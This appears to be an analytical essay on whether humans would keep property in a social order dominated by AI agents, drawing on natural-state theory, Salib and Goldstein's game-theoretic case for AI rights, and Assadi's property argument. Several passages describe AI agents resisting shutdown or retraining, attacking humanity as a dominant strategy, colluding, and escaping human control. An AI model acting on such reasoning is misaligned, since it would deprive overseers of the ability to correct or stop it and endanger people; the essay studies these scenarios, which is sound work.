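# Humans as rent-holding members or excluded outsiders in a social order shared with AI agents

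## How a dominant coalition keeps order, and who is left outside it

AI agents are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps, and they could own property or make contracts if the law allowed it. If such agents, or a few people commanding them, came to hold most of a society's productive power and means of force, ordinary people might still own houses, savings and shares under laws that protect owners. Writers on AI disagree about whether ordinary people would keep this property. Some expect people to stay safe as members of a legal and economic order shared with AI agents. Others expect the powerful to divide the privileges among themselves and leave everyone else with whatever rights are convenient.

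The pessimists can draw on an older theory, which concerns human societies only. In *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, North, Wallis and Weingast (2006) argue that most societies contain violence by giving dangerous people privileges that are valuable only while peace lasts. They expanded the argument in a 2009 book, *Violence and Social Orders*. In such a society, which they call a natural state or limited access order, a coalition of powerful members keeps order by sharing privileges and limiting everyone else's access to them. By their account, this has been the usual form of human society for about 10,000 years, and examples include the Roman and Ottoman empires and most developing countries today.

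### Two specialists in violence

The argument starts from a deliberately simple case with many small groups and no government. Some individuals specialise in violence, and two of them live close together. Each protects a few clients, and each is the other's biggest threat. Both would gain from peace, but whoever disarms first risks death, so neither does and the fighting continues.

In the solution North and colleagues describe, each specialist recognises the other's control over particular land, labour and capital. The surplus from those assets is a rent to the specialist who holds them. A rent is what an asset or position pays its holder above what the holder could get from its next best use. People produce more when nobody is raiding them, so rents are higher in peace than in war, and a specialist who attacks loses the difference. If the difference is large enough, each can see that the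 other would lose by attacking, so each can believe the other's promise not to attack. Both keep their weapons, partly to balance each other and partly to intimidate their own clients.

Suppose each estate yields its holder 10 a year in peace and 4 a year in wartime. A specialist who captures both estates but has to keep fighting off challengers draws 8 a year, less than the 10 he had in peace. Because even winning would leave him worse off, the bargain can survive when the two specialists are not equally strong.

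This assumes that new rivals could emerge later, a condition North and colleagues put in a footnote. A winner who was sure that none would emerge would do better to vanquish the other specialist, impose peace and keep everything. In the figures above, he would restore both estates to their peacetime yield and draw 20 a year. He would also want good odds of winning, since at even odds his expected income is 10, which he already has without risking his life. North and colleagues set this case aside on the ground that another specialist in violence always arises. That is a generalisation from human history, and it is where AI could make the most difference.

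For the same reason, a coalition rarely lets one faction command all the armed forces. Factions without soldiers could not defend their share of the surplus, so they would have a strong reason to arm. North and colleagues acknowledge that one faction sometimes seizes control of the whole military, but they think the result would probably be a tyranny and doubt that it would last. In most natural states, then, several members have violence potential, meaning the capacity to organise or credibly threaten force on a scale that others must take into account.

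### Elites, clients and everyone else

Leaders gain when the land and people they control produce more, so they have reason to encourage trade and the division of labour. A leader might give one trader the exclusive right to manage trade across the group's border. The trader earns a rent from this right, so he wants the leader to stay in power. Leaders make similar grants to clergy, educators and governors. A dominant coalition forms in this way, made up of the powerful individuals and organisations whose agreement not to fight keeps a natural state together. Its members are the elite, and everyone else is non-elite.

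Most members of the elite never fight, but each needs an ally who does. The coalition may break down into civil war, and a merchant or bishop without armed allies would then be at the mercy of those who have them.

A dominant coalition cannot grow indefinitely. Each new member improves its chance of survival by less than the last and leaves smaller rents for the others. When the rents get too small, members have little reason to stay. Growth also weakens elite members' threats to withdraw their support, which partly protect their rights, because losing one member matters little to a very large coalition.

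Non-elites cannot make such a threat. North and colleagues argue that because the coalition can survive without their support, non-elites cannot rely on its promises to protect them, whatever the constitution says. They suffer less violence than they would without the arrangement, but their property rights are weaker than those of the elite, and the state does not back their organisations.

A large company or association needs an outside party to enforce agreements that its members would not always keep on their own. In a natural state, the coalition enforces agreements for its own members but not for others, and it can keep competitors out this way without banning anything. One of the paper's examples is the difficulty of starting a T-shirt factory in Peru, which the economist Hernando de Soto documented. Non-elites respond by investing less in equipment and skills. Some also work slowly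 or hide what they have, so that the powerful cannot easily tell how much there is to take. These responses make the society poorer, but the coalition accepts the loss, up to a point, because wider access would reduce the rents on which the peace depends.

Clients stand between the members and the outsiders. A patron extends some of his own protection to people who give him votes, labour or loyalty in return. In many poorer countries, politically favoured users get public water below cost and owe their support in exchange. A client is better off than an outsider, but his protection is a favour that lasts only as long as the patron finds him useful and stays powerful.

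People outside the coalition seem less safe than Kling suggests in *North, Weingast, and Wallis*. Kling likens the coalition to a crime syndicate that takes in any group able to organise violence, and adds that outsiders cannot get rich but can at least live in peace and security. The 2006 paper says that violence falls under a natural state but that civil war is always possible. Wallis and North (2010), in *Defining the State*, observe that societies whose governments cannot discipline powerful private groups regularly terrorise their populations, sometimes to the point of genocide. The theory explains why the powerful refrain from fighting one another, but it offers much less reason to expect that they will treat outsiders well.

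In an open access order, by contrast, any citizen may form organisations and the same rules apply to all. North and colleagues count about two dozen such societies, all developed within the last 300 years. The government has a monopoly on legitimate force, but competition restrains it. If it breaks the rules, firms, parties and associations founded for other purposes can organise a response. Capital and workers can move elsewhere, and a government that relies on broad taxes loses revenue when it damages the economy. Ordinary people therefore have some protection without belonging to an elite, although part of it comes from being productive and able to take their work elsewhere. In this theory, formal rules alone would not protect them, because elections function differently once the powerful can prevent rivals from organising.

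This account is offered as the skeleton of a framework and supported with historical illustrations, which are weaker evidence than a test would be. Later work has tried to strengthen it. *Understanding the economics of limited access orders* ties the argument more explicitly to incentives and production, and *The economics of the limited access order*, by van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, uses mathematical modelling.

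### The ability to organise

In their 2010 paper, Wallis and North also concede that the book lacked a theory of the state, and that it was a mistake to begin with people who already possess violence potential. The violence that matters in any society is organised, and someone has to organise it. They point out that one person cannot hold down a group by force for long, because everyone has to sleep. So a group that coerces other people must have some reason besides coercion to stay together.

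In the retold story, each of the two specialists, X and Y, leads a following, such as a kin group, an ethnic group or a patron's network. Each can call on the other for outside support when he makes arrangements with his own followers. Because each serves as a credible third party for the other, both can run larger and more complicated organisations than they could alone, and they draw rents from those organisations. They would lose the rents if they fought, so the income gives them a reason to keep the peace that makes their followings possible. Rents that lower society's total output would stabilise the coalition just as well as rents that raise it, provided that they depend on X and Y continuing to cooperate.

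Wallis and North define the state as the organisation that organises other organisations. The formal government may be only the visible part of the state, with much of the power held privately. A society becomes open access when the government takes over the role of organising other organisations, recognising any that follow the rules and outlawing private violence.

Neither paper is about AI, but the remark about sleep is clearly relevant to it. Rulers have always had to share their gains with soldiers, officials and informers because they could not do the work alone. Machines that reliably did the guarding and watching on one person's orders would let a ruler share with fewer people, perhaps very few. AI agents might also become powerful themselves, even without weapons, if many people and firms came to depend on them to coordinate and to enforce agreements.

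### Coalitions of AI agents, and of people who command AI

AI agents might form the dominant coalition themselves, each with some violence potential and with privileges that the others respect. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an early version of this, an "AI Leviathan" in which cooperating AIs band together against those that would exploit others, and delegate power in exchange for protection and order. The paper proposes this as a safeguard, but if it worked like a natural state, it would protect only its participants and any people whom a powerful AI agent had a reason to shelter. People would otherwise be protected only if they counted as participants.

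Alternatively, the coalition might consist of a few people who use AI as an instrument. A 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, distinguishes rule by an AI from rule by a dictator who controls the leading AI company or by a government that uses AI to make opposition impossible. A few people could gain such power without a coup. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, whose views Qureshi summarises, thinks that elections, courts and strikes could all continue while no longer having much effect on a small elite with very capable AI. Strictly speaking, a single unchallenged dictator would not be running a natural state, because he would be the winner in the footnote, with no later rival to fear. The theory applies where several companies, governments or AI agents can hurt one another and have to reach agreements.

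Under either kind of coalition, other people might be rent-holding members, protected clients or excluded. Members would hold property or positions that the rest of the coalition has reason to respect. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein hope for roughly this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which proposes letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can, so that humans and AIs both profit from repeated small dealings. Guive Assadi has a similar hope in *The case for AI property rights*, where he expects AIs with property to want the legal system preserved. Legal title alone does not make someone a member in this sense. Someone living on dividends from an AI company is a rentier, a person who lives from property or transfers rather than work, and may be rich, but whether he is a member depends on what the powerful would lose by taking his shares.

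The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) gives a fairly concrete picture of life for clients, in a scenario where slow governments give way to private providers. Careers come to rely openly on patronage, and cities reincorporate as company towns that finance security through land rents. Few people venture outside the secure zones unless they can afford guards. Residents are safe inside them on the company's terms. Those terms may be decent as long as companies compete for residents, and the scenario emphasizes people's freedom to leave. But a resident whom no company wants has nothing to bargain with and would be among the excluded, who have neither a rent nor a patron and can hope at most for the general peace.

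As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a full application of the natural state to AI. *Limited Access Orders*, an unsigned entry in the You On AI Encyclopedia, briefly compares the natural state to a handful of leading AI laboratories. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses a related theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) studies AI agents inside firms, using Masahiko Aoki's work on the firm and Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources.

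The closest attempt is by the economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He asks when an AI far stronger than humanity, and indifferent to its welfare, would hold back from taking everything. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival, and the AI cares little about the future. For the case of a single dominant AI that people cannot escape, he draws on Mancur Olson's theory of the self-interested ruler, who leaves his subjects enough to keep them producing. North and colleagues reject that way of modelling the state because it treats the state as a single actor, when it is always an organisation of several. Thompson does consider rival AIs, each with a monopoly of theft in its own area, but he mentions collusion among them only in passing, as one way people might lose the option to flee. A theory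 of the dominant coalition would have to start with that collusion, since its subject is how rivals manage to collude and what they then do with everybody else.

The view that most people would end up excluded therefore has to be put together from several writers. *Intelligence Curse* argues that when AI can do all the work, states and companies no longer have an incentive to care about regular people. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, argues that strikes fail because nobody needs the strikers, conspiracies fail because an AI analyst can watch each person, and revolts fail against drones. Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) cites the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as a historical precedent, but treats the scenario as a tail risk. *Extreme power concentration* surveys this kind of writing and finds only a few groups and scattered individuals working on it.

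These arguments are mostly about ordinary people losing their usefulness, and with it their power to refuse. They deal less with relations among the powerful, where the natural state theory is strongest. Members of a coalition need to trust one another's promises about property. People with no force and no useful work might keep what they own if members could not break promises to ordinary owners without alarming each other. That protection would be gone if members could tell ordinary owners apart from coalition members, and knew that everyone else in the coalition could too.

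## Protection through trade between people and AI agents

The two specialists in violence kept the peace because each would have lost income by fighting. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, apply similar reasoning to people and AI agents in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026). They propose giving AI agents the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. These rights would let each side earn more by trading with the other than it could take by force. People would then be fairly safe, because an AI agent that attacked them would destroy its own trading partners.

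The argument covers agents of moderate power, which are strong enough that people cannot be sure of controlling them but too weak to defeat humanity easily and without risk. Their goals also differ at least partly from those of the people around them.

### Why each side would attack

An AI system is currently the property of its owner. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. Either outcome would stop the system from achieving its goals, so a capable system has reason to resist, and to do it in a way that leaves people unable to strike back. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, people and AI agents. Each can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other side for good. The payoffs are illustrative:

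| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI agents attack** | 1,000 each | AI agents 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI agents ignore** | AI agents 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI agents get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring people. If people ignore the agents, the agents get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring people. Attacking is the agents' best choice whatever people do, which makes it their dominant strategy, and the same is true for people. Both sides end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

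The result depends on assuming that striking is better than being struck, and that the winner can use what the loser would have consumed. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Welfare protections and private-law rights

Salib and Goldstein model a law against needlessly deleting AI systems. Under this law, people can still make AI agents work for them but have to treat them better. Agents now do better by obeying than by fighting (a payoff of 1,500 against 1,000), and people still do better by exploiting agents than by leaving them alone (3,500 against 3,000), so neither side starts a war.

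This peace is fragile. It must give AI agents more than 1,000 and leave people more than 3,000, so there must be over 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no welfare protection can solve it. AI agents would also have trouble trusting the protection, because whatever it gives them comes out of what people could otherwise extract from them, and they would expect people to take it back when they could.

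Contracts are different because both parties gain. A buyer and seller who cannot enforce a deal face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both trade honestly, but one who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. If a court can make the cheater pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain. People and AI agents could not use a contract to promise not to destroy each other, since no court would be left to enforce it. But they could trade some computing time for a vaccine, and then trade again the next day.

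The other two rights support the first. Without property rights, an agent could lose its payment to anyone who took it, including its owner. If the agent had no tort rights, which allow it to sue over damage, people could threaten to wreck its servers instead of making it an offer.

### The repeated game

In the combined game, each side gets 3 from each round of honest trade. A side that attacks a partner who is still trading gets 5,000 in total, and the game ends. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, so a side that expects to trade for that long does better by not attacking.

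War remains possible even then. If AI agents expect people to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so they should attack too. Each side therefore has to guess what the other will do. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by serving as a focal point, a solution that many parties follow because they expect one another to. They would grant AI agents rights early, while people could still gain by exploiting them, because that would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than granting rights later.

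Their appendix works through a shorter, three-round case. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent finishes with 10 and the opponent with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 2. Honest trade adds 4 to each side's score every round, for a total of 12. Since this is more than the 10 from attacking, both sides can rationally trade to the end.

This works because the scoring rule sets an attacker's total at 10 whenever it attacks, so an agent that trades for two rounds and then attacks loses the 8 it has already earned. In practice it would presumably keep those gains. Attacking in the last round would then bring a total of 18, compared with 12 for trading, so both sides would attack. Expecting this, each side would also attack in the second round, when attacking a trusting partner brings 10 and trading brings only 4, plus 2 from the war that follows. The same comparison applies in the first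 round, so they would fight from the start. Trade can still keep the peace if nobody knows which round will be the last, and Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

They also leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally mean only that more rounds are needed. That is true only if the discounting is slight. If each round's gain is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/*d* in total. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%, or about 3% a year if the rounds are weekly. A less patient player would attack however long the trading could last. The exact threshold means little, since the payoffs are invented, but the argument holds only if players are patient or trade is large compared with what a player could win by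 war.

### Why trade might be worth more than war

War uses up some resources, destroys others and may end in defeat. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of everything, with each side equally likely to win. Each can expect 40% on average from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. Trade then adds to the total, because each side gives up things it values less than what it receives.

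They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is reasonable evidence that trade makes war less attractive between human groups, which cannot manufacture substitutes for each other at will.

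Avoiding a war may not be enough to protect people's property. If AI agents had a 95% chance of winning the same war, they could expect to get 76% of all resources by fighting, and people could expect 4%. Both would still prefer a peaceful settlement, but people might have to accept one that left them with little more than 4%.

### What people could sell

At first people would have plenty to offer, since they own the chips, land and power stations. But they can sell these only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that after such a sale, the AI agents' best strategy would again be to seize what people had left, unless human labour remained valuable to the agents. People might stay better than machines at a few tasks for some time, but Salib and Goldstein think even this advantage will probably run out. The long-run argument therefore rests on comparative advantage.

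Someone has a comparative advantage in a task when they give up less than others by doing it, even if they are worse at it. Suppose an AI agent has only a few chips, and each earns $1,000 an hour doing research. A chip could instead control a robot that services ten server racks an hour, while a person can service only one. Each rack the agent services then costs it $100 in lost research. If a person could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, both gain when the agent hires them at any wage between $20 and $100 an hour.

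Salib and Goldstein give the example of an agent that wants to find prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so the agent always has a better use for its chips than looking after its server racks. The better it is at finding primes, the more it gives up by doing anything else, and so the more it could afford to pay for help.

Now suppose anyone can build and run another chip and robot for $2 an hour. The agent can then add a machine that services ten racks an hour, at 20 cents a rack, rather than take a chip away from research. A person takes an hour to service one rack, so nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents an hour to do it. The person can still find work at 19 cents an hour, so comparative advantage has not disappeared, but nobody can live on that wage.

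*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a general version of this result, in which wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Such a wage could be high if computing power stayed scarce. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that wages could instead fall too low to live on.

Copying AI agents removes the limit that normally leaves work for less able people. The best accountant in a city has limited hours and has to turn clients away. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI agent with a much better reputation than its rivals could monopolise a market, because it can be in many places at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time, or billions of agents using more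 efficient open models. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. A wage of $20 an hour that fell at the same rate would be about $1.50 a year later. Work that needs a robot would presumably get cheaper more slowly.

People could also be priced out of the things they need, even if wages held up. AI agents need electricity, and the machines that run them take up land. Suppose the land that feeds one person could instead hold solar panels worth $50,000 a year to AI agents. A farmer would have to match that rent, and the price of food would have to cover it. Salib and Goldstein say that if energy is what limits AI agents, they will have an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They hope a powerful AI might build fusion reactors, so that chips become the limit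 instead of energy. This would help keep food prices down, but it would also make the machines that replace workers cheaper to run.

### The authors' replies

In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a commenter objected that new AI workers could be created on demand, so people would soon have no useful work. Salib agreed that there were no guarantees. If covering the Earth in solar panels were by far the cheapest way for AI agents to get what they lacked, he wrote, "we may be doomed." But he thought useful trade would last longer than most people assume, and compared humanity to South Korea trading with the United States. Americans are richer per person, but trade raised incomes across Korea, including in industries that export nothing. Similarly, AI agents might own almost everything while people lived very well on the rest.

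The comparison is weaker than it looks. American companies could not produce substitutes for Korean workers whenever they needed more. Koreans also had a state and territory of their own, whereas people and AI agents might bid for the same land and power.

Salib went further in the 2025 podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that people could have a comparative advantage and still earn less than they need to live on, and that explaining a task to a much slower human might cost more than the work was worth. Salib agreed that both could happen, and said that a huge oversupply of labour could push wages almost to zero, "and everybody dies."

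He argued that peace requires only that it not be obvious to either side that useful trade will end soon, not a guarantee that trade will be permanent. He accepted that if both sides could foresee the end, the conflict would happen now instead of later. Filan asked, half joking, whether this meant that nobody should investigate the question.

Salib's more practical answer was to use the trading period to improve the later outcome. AI agents might accept limits on their own development as a condition of keeping their rights. The law review article suggests other duties, such as not buying weapons or political influence and not getting better at certain tasks that people still do best. Courts would set penalties based on how much a violation helped an agent escape control, even if the violation had not yet caused harm. These duties would deter an agent only while it had wealth and trading rights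 to lose and preferred obeying to fighting.

### Peace for a time, or for good

The model supports the claim that trade could prevent war during a transition, as long as AI agents would risk heavy losses in a war, still gain from what people sell, and cannot tell when those gains will end. It does not show that trade would protect people permanently. Each side's gain of 3 per round is an assumption of the model, and the dispute is about whether people could keep earning their share.

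The temporary peace also depends on what both sides expect to follow it. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that wages will probably rise with automation up to some threshold and then suddenly collapse. If people and AI agents both believed this, they could foresee the end of useful trade, and the side that expected to become weaker would have a reason to attack early.

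Salib and Goldstein argue that giving rights to moderately powerful agents would at worst delay a war that would otherwise come almost immediately. The delay would be valuable if people used it well. But they recognise that the delay could also make the war worse, if agents used their earnings to become so powerful that they no longer feared or needed people. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) points out that a collapse in wages would not necessarily make people poor, since they could live on investments. But their safety would then have to come from something other than selling their work.

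### Whether AI agents could trust people

AI agents would also need to believe that people will not confiscate what they earn. Salib and Goldstein argue that people would refrain because they would lose too much future trade. They note that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. This is good evidence that outsiders can hold property without political power. However, many immigrants and companies can leave, and a foreign company's home government may retaliate.

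The game also leaves out partial confiscation, the most tempting kind. A player can cheat on one deal or try to destroy the other side, but it cannot take 40% of the other's savings and keep trading. Governments can do this, and they may judge that AI agents would tolerate it.

In a later essay, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein argue that AI agents will work harder and invent more if they keep their earnings. They calculate that if AI agents consumed half of all resources, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. To limit inequality, they would tax and redistribute large fortunes, whether people or AI agents hold them.

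A known tax that also falls on people is very different from confiscation. But AI agents without votes could not stop the rate from rising, and the more they owned, the more revenue a higher rate would raise. In the essay's example, taking everything AI agents consume would at first double what people have. Salib told Filan that a tax on AI transactions would make cooperation slightly less beneficial, and could lead to conflict when the choice between the two was already close.

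The promise looks weaker still in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein expect that if AI agents did something terrifying, people would unite against sharing the world with them, and AI rights would probably not stand in the way. They offer this as reassurance that granting rights too early is not very dangerous. The same prospect should worry a law-abiding AI agent, which could lose everything because of what another agent did.

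Growing AI power creates a similar difficulty. The authors say trading rights avoid the usual temptation to crush a rival before it gets stronger, because both sides profit from trade. Yet they oppose giving AI agents a right to improve themselves, partly because people who expected to be overtaken could no longer make believable promises about other rights. Successful trade might also make people fear being overtaken, since wealth can buy computing power and weapons.

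Finally, treating people as a single player hides that some of them could profit from breaking the promise. A company that shuts down an AI agent gets the benefit, while everyone shares the danger of retaliation. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and used those assets to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, but the king and nobility could do little to stop the Inquisition. Portugal's overall interest in protecting its merchants did not restrain an institution that was powerful enough to act alone and lived off what it seized.

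## Protection through a property rule that AI agents also need

People with no useful work to sell might still be safe if AI agents had some other reason to respect their property. The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for this in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had just attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but he thought a shared law mattered more. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They would hardly base the choice on a survey of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing where to retire would care less about the demand for their skills, but just as much about the rest.

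Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will be in the retiree's position, with little to offer. They will mostly need robots to be law-abiding enough to respect human property. Their savings should then buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. His condition is that robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people.

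Retirees usually get this protection without asking, because the working population needs the same courts that protect a pensioner's house. But retirees can also choose among many countries and leave a bad one, while people may have only one society of robots to live in. Hanson's post doesn't explain why robots would keep one law for everybody. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look, talk and act differently. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That is probably true, but law matters most if developers fail to make AI want this.

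*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another reply to Hanson, gives a reason for robots to keep the law. It treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade most of the powerful to break that promise together, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. If the robbery succeeds, the robbers belong to a smaller group that has shown it will rob minorities, and many of them could be robbed next. Neither deterrent depends on kindness, so both might restrain AI agents.

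### Assadi's argument

In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Guive Assadi builds a full argument on the fear of being next. Salib and Goldstein count on AI agents wanting to hire people, but Assadi wants his argument to hold even if no AI agent has any use for human work and people live entirely on income from what they own. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says he would give rights to AI agents whose goals stay fairly consistent over time. These agents could refuse work, earn wages and own land or shares. People would no longer own the agents, but they could still own land, chip makers and the companies that build AI.

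The argument has three premises:

1. AI agents need secure property. It lets them coordinate, much as owning a house saves someone from looking for an empty one every night, and it gives them a reason to work and invest.
2. If AI agents took human property by force, every AI owner would fear being next. Owners would then work and invest less, so even those who kept everything would find less to buy.
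3. Switching to a rule that excludes people would cost AI agents more than it yielded.

It follows that AI agents with property of their own would leave human property alone, even if they could easily take it.

Assadi doubts that feelings about ownership explain property even among people, so he does not assume that AI agents would share them. Hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and one who refuses may face ridicule, then exile, and sometimes murder. Secure property is common to large, complex societies, and Assadi concludes that it exists because it solves their coordination problems. An AI agent that cared only about paperclips would face the same problems. It could work, invest and buy paperclips, and it might expect to do better this way than through a revolution.

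The third premise depends on how people's share of wealth compares with the fraction of value that the fear caused by a seizure would destroy. Suppose people own 5% of all wealth and AI agents own 95%. Taking everything would raise the agents' share to 100%, but if the seizure frightened owners enough to cut the value of all wealth by a tenth, the agents would hold only 90% of the original total. As a group, they gain only if people's share is larger than the fraction destroyed. The temptation therefore shrinks as people's share shrinks, which helps Assadi's argument because he expects AI agents to own most property eventually. It is still uncertain whether a seizure from people would frighten AI owners, and how much.

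### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. They don't do this partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the bigger reason is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere and cause an economic catastrophe.

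He told Filan that the example is hypothetical, not evidence, and Alaska's safety has other explanations. A trillion dollars shared among everyone else in the country comes to about $3,000 each. Alaskans also work, vote and own guns. Filan said his own position is much like an Alaskan's, so he can easily imagine being next. But an AI agent might not identify with a person who produces nothing.

Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy from 1918 to 1921 of nationalising industry without compensation, requisitioning food from peasants and suppressing private trade. In the interview, he says industrial output and heavy industry each fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

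The economic historians Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed output in these years for the territory that became the Soviet Union. Their estimates imply the falls in the last two columns:

| | Assadi's figure | 1913 to 1921 | 1917 to 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 80% (heavy industry) | 84% | 78% |
| All industry | 80% | 74% | 66% |
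| Farming | 40% (grain only) | 55% | 44% |
| Income per head | none given | 63% | 51% |

Assadi's figures are about right for large factories and farms but somewhat high for industry as a whole, because small workshops held up better. Part of the fall since 1913 came before the Bolsheviks took power. Money wages had lost 96% of their prewar value by the end of the war, more than Assadi says, but by then workers were living largely on barter and stored goods.

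A civil war was going on at the same time, so confiscation may not have been the main cause. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, think it probably was. Half of the fall in large-scale industry happened in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces with fighting, but also by 12% in provinces without any. The economy also did not revive when the fighting stopped. Harrison and Markevich add that nobody has yet settled the question, and Russia suffered other blows, including the loss of Ukraine's grain, runaway inflation and bad weather in 1921.

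This is good evidence that production collapses when producers cannot keep what they make. The Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it and gave them almost nothing in return, so peasants had no reason to grow more than they needed to eat. Taking property from people who produce nothing would not have this direct effect. It would reduce output only if it also frightened the producers, which is Assadi's second premise.

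The aristocracy's estates were among the first property the Bolsheviks seized, and most of the land went to peasant communities. This doesn't seem to have alarmed the peasants, and according to Harrison and Markevich, the Bolsheviks gained some loyalty from them. By the early summer of 1918, the government was requisitioning the peasants' grain. Their property was taken next, as Assadi's argument predicts, but that risk had not led them to defend the landlords. AI agents might foresee such a risk better than the peasants did, or they might be just as glad to receive property taken from humans.

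### Rules that would leave people out

AI agents could keep secure property for themselves under a different rule. Assadi considers three such rules, and most of the conditions on his argument come from his reasons for rejecting them.

In one scenario, a single superintelligence owns everything. It would have no trading partners to frighten, so the argument gives no reason to expect restraint. Assadi answers that AI will probably improve too gradually for one system to get far ahead of all the others. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and progress can become explosive. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But AI companies were also adding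 chips and data during those years, and they could not add much of either during a sudden explosion. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10%.

He also expects AI agents to depend on people for some time because their abilities are so uneven. When he wrote the essay, AI systems could solve mathematics olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. Such gaps can close quickly, though, and his argument depends on a period of joint work long enough for AI agents to build up wealth under human law and come to rely on that law. Even if progress is slow, AI agents can work beside people for decades and still own nothing they would fear to lose, as long as the law treats them as property.

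A second possible rule gives property only to agents with superhuman skill at coordination. If AI agents could act together perfectly, they would not need property rights to solve coordination problems, and they could rob people without falling out among themselves. Assadi doubts that they will ever coordinate that well. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide what they know or cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. AI agents might show each other their internal workings, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems themselves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement on its makers, but one party could hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated party might be unable to check for.

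Even if AI agents coordinate imperfectly, they could still do it so much better than people that they leave people out. Assadi replied with Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they cannot talk to them. If ants could understand an offer, they would be useful for cleaning the insides of pipes. Filan answered that far more capable AI agents might have ways of doing business that people could no more understand than ants can understand wages. Assadi responded that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand how Amazon is organised, but Amazon does not take his stock, because both are part of the same property system.

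The comparison helps Assadi on one point, because it shows that an owner can be safe without being as sophisticated as his neighbours. But Amazon does not run the courts that protect the ice cream seller. If AI agents did most of the judging and policing, the seller would rely for protection on the same agents that might want his stock.

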